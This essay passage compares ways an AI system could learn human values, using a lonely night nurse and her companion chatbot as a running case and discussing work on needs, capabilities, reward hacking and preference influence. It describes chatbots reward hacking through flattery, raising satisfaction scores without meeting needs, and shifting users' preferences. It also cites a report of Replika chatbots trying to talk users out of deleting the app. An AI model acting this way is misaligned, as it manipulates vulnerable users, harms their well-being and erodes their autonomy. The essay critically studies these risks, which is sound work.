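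The dispute matters most to constructivists, because on their view people's reasons depend on the values they start from. If everyone starts with much the same motives, people in different societies may reach similar conclusions after reflecting, as Yudkowsky hoped when he proposed extrapolating humanity's wishes. If society creates the motives, people from two societies could reason perfectly, agree on every fact and still end up with incompatible values, and there would be no further truth that made either wrong. If people share motives but weigh them differently, they would agree in part. Most might reject hunger and humiliation, for example, but still disagree about how much leisure to give up for food security.

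## What an AI system should learn under each account

Suppose the nurse takes a job in a city where she knows nobody. She works nights, sleeps most of the day, and starts talking to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act like a friend. Two months later she talks to it for three hours a day. She says she enjoys it, and she has twice put off joining a choir.

Consider a woman who works night shifts and spends three hours talking to a chatbot. A system that learned only from her behaviour would record a strong preference for talking to chatbots and help her do more of it. A developer who believes that people everywhere need company might take the three hours as a sign that she lacks it. A developer who thinks social conditions form preferences might ask whether the night shifts made her want this, and whether the chatbot now does too. Systems designed around these beliefs would learn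 different things from different data and go wrong in different ways.

### Needs as an assumption, a minimum or a target

The most cautious way to use a list of needs is as a starting assumption. Suppose the system begins with odds of 4 to 1 that the nurse talks to the chatbot because she wants company rather than because she enjoys chatbots. Her three hours a day fit both explanations equally well, so they don't change the odds. Then her sister visits for a weekend, and the nurse doesn't open the app. If 90% of people who want company would leave it closed, and 30% of people who enjoy chatbots would, the odds rise to 12 to 1. If she had opened it, the odds would have fallen. But when no observation favours one explanation over the other, which is common given the limits on inferring rewards from behaviour, the system keeps the odds the developer chose.

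A system can also treat a need as a minimum to protect. It would follow the nurse's preferences unless doing so left her with almost no human contact. This design relies on the best-supported part of the case for needs, that going without certain things harms people everywhere. It doesn't require anyone to know how much the nurse values company compared with money. The minimum is hard to set, because one evening a month with friends is plenty for some people and miserable for others. For people above the minimum, the design gives no guidance beyond their preferences.

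The boldest option is to have the system try to meet people's needs as fully as it can. The proposal to define human values as evolved adaptations takes a similar approach. The danger lies in how satisfaction of those needs is measured. To find out whether people's need for relatedness is satisfied, psychologists mostly ask them how connected they feel. A chatbot trained to raise the nurse's answer from 2 out of 5 to 4 could do it by helping her make friends, by making her feel close to the chatbot, or by persuading her that most friendships are shallow. A questionnaire that otherwise works well may stop working when a system is rewarded for changing the answers.

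### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues judge relationships between people and AI systems by the needs in Deci and Ryan's theory. They think it matters little whether the system feels anything, because a person who believes she is in a relationship will act as if she is. They expect more people to believe this as systems remember their users and do more for them, since people feel close to someone they share a history with and couldn't easily replace.

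Kirk and colleagues call the main danger social reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot uses flattery or affection to get longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Training for approval can produce flattery even if nobody intends it. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that Replika chatbots had tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

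Each need raises a dilemma for the nurse's chatbot. When she has to send a colleague a message she finds awkward to write, the chatbot could please her tonight by writing it for her, or serve her need for competence by helping her get better at writing such messages. Her autonomy is at risk because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. If the chatbot agrees that the choir sounds tiring and she stays at home, it's hard to tell how far that was her own decision. As for relatedness, the chatbot may ease her loneliness, but if she mostly talks to something that never disagrees with her or cancels plans, she may become worse at coping when friends do. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to a chatbot, so the two could reinforce each other.

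The evidence on AI companions is mixed. Some users say their companions relieve loneliness, and others describe dependence. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and socialise less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

It's also unclear whether a chatbot can meet the need for relatedness, since part of that need is to be cared for. A chatbot may meet the need if feeling cared for is enough, but if someone has to really care, it is probably one of Max-Neef's pseudo-satisfiers. Deci and Ryan's criterion suggests testing whether people whose company comes mostly from chatbots suffer harm that people with friends don't. That would take years of data, and fluent companion chatbots haven't existed for long.

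### Options the nurse can actually use

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) applies Sen and Nussbaum's approach to AI tools by asking whether a tool expands or restricts the central capabilities on Nussbaum's list. One of these is affiliation, roughly the ability to live with and for other people. Ratti and Graves intended this as a guide for auditors of AI tools, especially in medicine, not as a target for machine learning. Still, it suggests that a system could learn which options a person has as well as which one she takes.

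This requires attention to conversion factors, the conditions that turn a resource into a real option. Ratti and Graves give the example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. The nurse's city may have forty choirs, but if they all rehearse at eight in the evening, when her shift starts, she can't join any. A system that had only her clicks would infer that she ignores choirs. If it also had her rota and the rehearsal times, it could suggest that she ask for Tuesdays off.

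If she gets her Tuesdays off and still prefers the chatbot, the capability approach leaves the choice to her. But it shares some of the problems of a protected minimum. Ratti and Graves concede that Nussbaum's threshold isn't clear and that expanding a capability isn't always good, since being able to become a hitman makes nobody better off, so somebody has to choose which capabilities to list. They also observe that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media has done for friendship. If people who grew up with companion chatbots counted talking to one as affiliation, an audit that used their understanding of the word would find nothing missing.

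### Too little guidance, or too much

Needs don't determine how the nurse should spend her Tuesday, since a choir and dinner with a colleague would both give her company. Needs can also conflict. Suppose that insisting on the choir would add 3 points to her relatedness and take 2 from her autonomy, while mentioning it once would add 1 to her relatedness and take nothing from her autonomy. The two options tie if both needs have equal weight, but any difference in the weights would make one option better, and a list of needs doesn't specify the weights.

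This objection is right, but it mostly counts against using needs alone. A system can use her needs to notice that something may be missing and her preferences to decide what to suggest. If she loves singing and hates restaurants, it should probably suggest the choir.

Paternalism is a more serious worry. A system that acts on what the nurse needs may override what she wants, and it may be wrong about what she needs. Even if it's right, many people would say that how she spends her evenings is her own business. Defenders can reply that autonomy is on the list of needs, so coercing her would frustrate one of them. This only partly answers the worry, because if autonomy is one need among several, a big enough gain in relatedness could outweigh it. Someone who thinks she has a right to decide for herself won't accept that trade, however large the gain.

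The seriousness of the worry depends on what the system does. A chatbot that mentions the choir acts much as a friend would. One that ends the conversation at midnight is more intrusive, though she might have asked for that setting. One that refuses to speak until she has phoned her sister has gone too far. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could use sound arguments to help someone change, if that person wants the help, or put small obstacles in the way of relying on it.

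The objection also applies to chatbots whose developers never thought about needs. A company that trains its chatbot to lengthen conversations has already decided that it wants the nurse to spend more of her evenings chatting, and the chatbot will influence her preferences even though it wasn't designed around her needs.

### When learning from behaviour preserves the conditions that formed it

Suppose the hospital's rota makes it nearly impossible for night nurses to meet outside work. After a year, most have stopped trying, and 80% talk to a chatbot every day, compared with 20% of day nurses. A system trained on this data would learn that night nurses like chatbots and recommend one to each new recruit. The recruits would then have less reason to complain about the rota, and the hospital less reason to change it. The same pattern would appear in next year's data. The system's predictions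 could remain accurate while it helped sustain what may be an adaptive preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role instead of treating preferences as the target, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards. A narrow tool would have criteria for its task, while a general assistant would follow an ideal of what makes a good assistant. The researchers imagine many systems, each following the norms people have agreed on for it, rather than one system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

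The data would then be people's judgements about how a companion chatbot ought to behave, rather than records of how they use one late at night. Developers may already have similar data. Tomašev and colleagues summarise Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as arguing that labellers who compare two answers are judging which is the better answer of its kind, not revealing what users prefer. Users, psychologists, families and companies might agree that a companion must never discourage a user's friendships or make her feel guilty for leaving. This rule would protect the nurse even on nights when she would rather the chatbot begged her to stay, and nobody would need to discover her true values first.

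But a structuralist will ask where the negotiators got their norms. In the households that Kandiyoti describes, a young bride and her mother-in-law might well agree that a household assistant should remind the bride to serve the men first. Negotiators also differ in power. For example, a company knows far more about its chatbot than a lonely user does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention egalitarian and contractualist methods among the ways to collect people's judgements. These methods could give weaker parties more protection, but they would also introduce a view of fairness that not every stakeholder shares.

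In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) keep values as the target but want a richer description of them. They object that a preference ranking mixes values with habit, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. They also describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection can become engagement figures inside a recommender system, daily active users inside the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. They therefore want to align institutions along with AI systems, which fits the structuralist view that changing only the chatbot would leave most of the nurse's surroundings unchanged.

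Edelman and colleagues argue that writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick models of value", which take a position on what counts as a value without settling which values people should have. A model might count something as a value only if people see it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. Or it might let a new value replace an old one only if the new one corrects an error or omission in the old one. They also mention London and Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which uses capabilities to separate trivial help from help that advances a person's plans.

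They illustrate the idea with a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant offers a slogan, such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", the interviewer tries to find out what they would look for in a response, such as compassion. In a similar interview, the nurse might say that in a good conversation she notices whether the other person remembers her and whether they ever need her help. A system could use this answer to identify what the chatbot lacks, even though she talks to it every day.

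An interviewing chatbot could also mistake a suggestion the user accepted for a value she already had, an error that Edelman and colleagues warn about in systems that learn values from text. The method does not reliably detect adaptive preferences either. A bride who sincerely sees serving her husband's family as part of a good life would pass the first test, and the second could help her only after she noticed an omission herself. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

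### Rewards that the system can change

All of these designs treat the nurse's values as something to discover. But the chatbot talks to her for three hours a day, possibly more than anyone else does, so it is becoming one of the things that shape her values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, expresses this mathematically. It replaces a fixed reward function with one that depends on θ, the person's state of mind. θ covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. The same evening can then have two scores if she evaluates it in two different states of mind.

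In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, he scores this at −100. After the first exposure, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old outlook. Assume that leaving him alone scores zero. If the system uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it will leave him alone. If it uses his preferences at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100, then +100, then +100, so the total exceeds zero from the third step. If it uses his final preferences, showing him conspiracy theories even once scores better than leaving him alone, because he approves afterwards.

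The initial preferences aren't always the best choice. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that used his initial preferences would keep him one, and would try to convert him back if he lost interest. The mathematics also doesn't show whether his earlier or later preferences are the right ones. If the example were about opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe a man acquiring a taste he is glad to have.

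Current training methods affect which of a person's changing preferences count, even though no one deliberately chose this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to using the preferences people have at each moment. RLHF is more like using final preferences, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it resembles using initial preferences.

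In the nurse's case, suppose the chatbot can either keep her talking all evening or encourage her to go to the choir. At first, she scores a week of talking all evening at −2 and a week of choir at 3. After a week of talking all evening, she would score another week of it at 5 and a week of choir at −1. If she goes to the choir instead, her preferences stay the same.

| Whose scores count | Better plan over three weeks | Better plan over ten weeks |
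|---|---|---|
| The nurse at the start | Choir (9 against −6) | Choir (30 against −20) |
| The nurse in each week | Choir (9 against 8) | Chatbot (43 against 30) |
| The nurse at the end | Chatbot (15 against 9) | Chatbot (50 against 30) |

Planning over a shorter period would protect her here if the system used her scores in each week. But Carroll and colleagues show that shorter planning can make things worse in other cases. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

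They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. One of their own proposals allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. For the nurse, if doing nothing scores zero, neither plan passes by itself, but alternating them does, because her present self rates the combination at an average of 0.5 a week and the self who prefers the chatbot rates it at 2. This compromise is less fair than it looks, because the second self will exist only if the chatbot creates her.

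If people have stable needs, those needs could provide a reward function that the chatbot can't change. Carroll and colleagues include a privileged reward function among the eight notions of alignment they compare, but object that somebody must decide which function to privilege. They add that even a fixed reward function can give a system an incentive to change what people want. Such influence could be acceptable if the nurse came to enjoy the choir, but less so if the chatbot frightened her into going.

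### Limits on influence

Anyone who talks to the nurse for three hours a day will affect her, so Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to govern influence instead of preventing it. They start from the claim that preferences change over time, form through interaction, and come in layers, from passing wants to abstract values. A system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through plans that respect five limits.

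1. It shouldn't set the layers against one another, for example by satisfying the nurse's wish to chat tonight in ways that undermine her commitment to being a good friend.
2. She should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
3. It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
4. It shouldn't make her more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants, such as whether the choir accepts beginners.
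5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

They also separate the chatbot's behavior from designers' choices about the interaction, such as whether the app messages her after a day away. A regulator can then examine those specific choices, even if nobody can explain the chatbot's individual replies.

The second limit has the weakness of using final preferences, because a successfully manipulated person also approves when she looks back. The third is supposed to prevent that. In simplified form, it requires

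Σ d(θ_t, θ⁰_t) ≤ B,

where d is the distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and with some baseline, and B is a budget. Each d must also stay below a cap. Suppose the chatbot makes the nurse slightly more confident with strangers in the first week, by 0.1, and she stays that way. The sum grows by 0.1 every week, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 weeks, although nothing has changed since the first. As written, then, the rule penalises lasting benefits as heavily as lasting harm. A limit on how fast preferences move would avoid this, but it would also let through a slow manipulation.

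Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without any intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences already reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They think an intervention may then be needed to preserve that person's agency. A structuralist would most want guidance on these cases, but Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the budget, and the measure of distance. Their proposal is a sketch, and they report no experiment. They sensibly add that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion should face stricter ones than a calculator.

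### A population of simulated users

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. They represented each person's values as 60 numbers, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for values specific to their group. Another set of numbers, called the environment, represented the values that would serve people best under current conditions, and it drifted over time. By default, each simulation ran for 10,000 steps.

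At each step, a person's values changed a little through random variation and the pull of the environment, her neighbours and her assistant. The assistant then updated its model of her values from her current ones. Because this model was always slightly out of date, the assistant pulled her towards her past values. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that "influence" might be a better name.

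For one person without neighbours, in an environment that moves steadily at speed v, they show that her values end up behind it by

v(α + λ) / (λw),

where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she adapts by herself. With their default values of 0.002 for v, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, she lags by 0.04 if the assistant has no influence. The lag is 0.08 when α is 0.1, and 0.24 when α is 0.5.

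The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is only v/λ, or 0.02, however much the assistant influences her. People in the model stop using an assistant only when it misunderstands them, so she would keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant understands her equally well whether it holds her back a lot or hardly affects her, so checking how well it knows her preferences wouldn't reveal the problem.

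They also subjected the population to sudden shocks, like those a new technology might cause, and measured how long people took to recover 90% of their earlier well-being. Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme shock, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants. Assistants did less damage if they updated faster or if they reduced their influence whenever a user was poorly adapted to the environment. Assistants that reduce their influence this way would be hard to build, because nobody can directly measure which values would best suit the nurse's circumstances.

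In another version, institutions also respond to what people value, which comes close to the structuralist's concern. If institutions respond as fast as people adapt, the paper's formula implies that society changes at a fraction of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce: 50% if assistants have no influence, 33% if α is 0.1, and 14% if α is 0.5. Assistants that faithfully reflect people's past values could therefore slow change across a whole society without anyone wanting that.

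These results come from equations, not from observing real users. The model assumes that everyone has an assistant and that its influence always pulls people towards past values, whereas a real chatbot could pull the nurse towards new ones. Its most important assumption here is that changing with the environment is good for people. If a society became more oppressive, the model would count those who resisted as badly adapted, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attachment to past values might then protect people. Similarly, if the nurse's city were reorganised around chatbots so that people who had stopped wanting friends got on best, the model would count her as better off if she stopped wanting them too. Treating a minimum level of human contact as a need would give some reason to count that change as a loss, which is a good argument for including needs even in a design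 that takes social influence seriously.

### The designs compared

| What the system learns | Main data | What the nurse's chatbot would do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences | Her choices and ratings | Talk for as long as she likes | It preserves the conditions that made her lonely |
| Whether her needs are met | Questionnaires, health, time with people | Notice that she is short of company and suggest some | It raises the score without meeting the need, or overrides her |
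| What she is able to do | Rota, transport, obstacles she reports | Help her get Tuesdays off | Nobody agrees on the list or the threshold |
| Norms for companion chatbots | Judgements by everyone with a stake | Never discourage her friendships | The norms favour whoever had most power |
| What she values and why | Interviews about meaningful choices | Look for company in which somebody needs her too | It suggests the values it then records |
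| How it is changing her | Her preferences over time, and a baseline | Limit its own influence and keep her options open | The baseline is already harmful, or the limits prevent real help |

In the nurse's second month, the designs in the last five rows would probably lead to similar behaviour. The chatbot would mention the choir, wouldn't make her feel bad about going, and would leave the decision to her. Its behaviour would differ more between designs if she went for a term, disliked it, and said a year later that the chatbot was all the company she wanted.

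If the chatbot measures her needs, it would look for signs of harm, such as poor sleep or low mood, and keep making suggestions if it found them. If it tracks her capabilities, it would check that she could still make friends if she changed her mind, and then leave her alone. Agreed norms would allow the arrangement as long as the chatbot had never discouraged her from seeing people. In an interview, she might say that she still wishes somebody needed her. To apply a limit on influence, the chatbot would have to estimate whether she would have become so content without it, which it can't observe. The company could estimate this for users in general by giving some new users a version that says much less and comparing their friendships with other users' a year later, although it would earn less from the people given that version.
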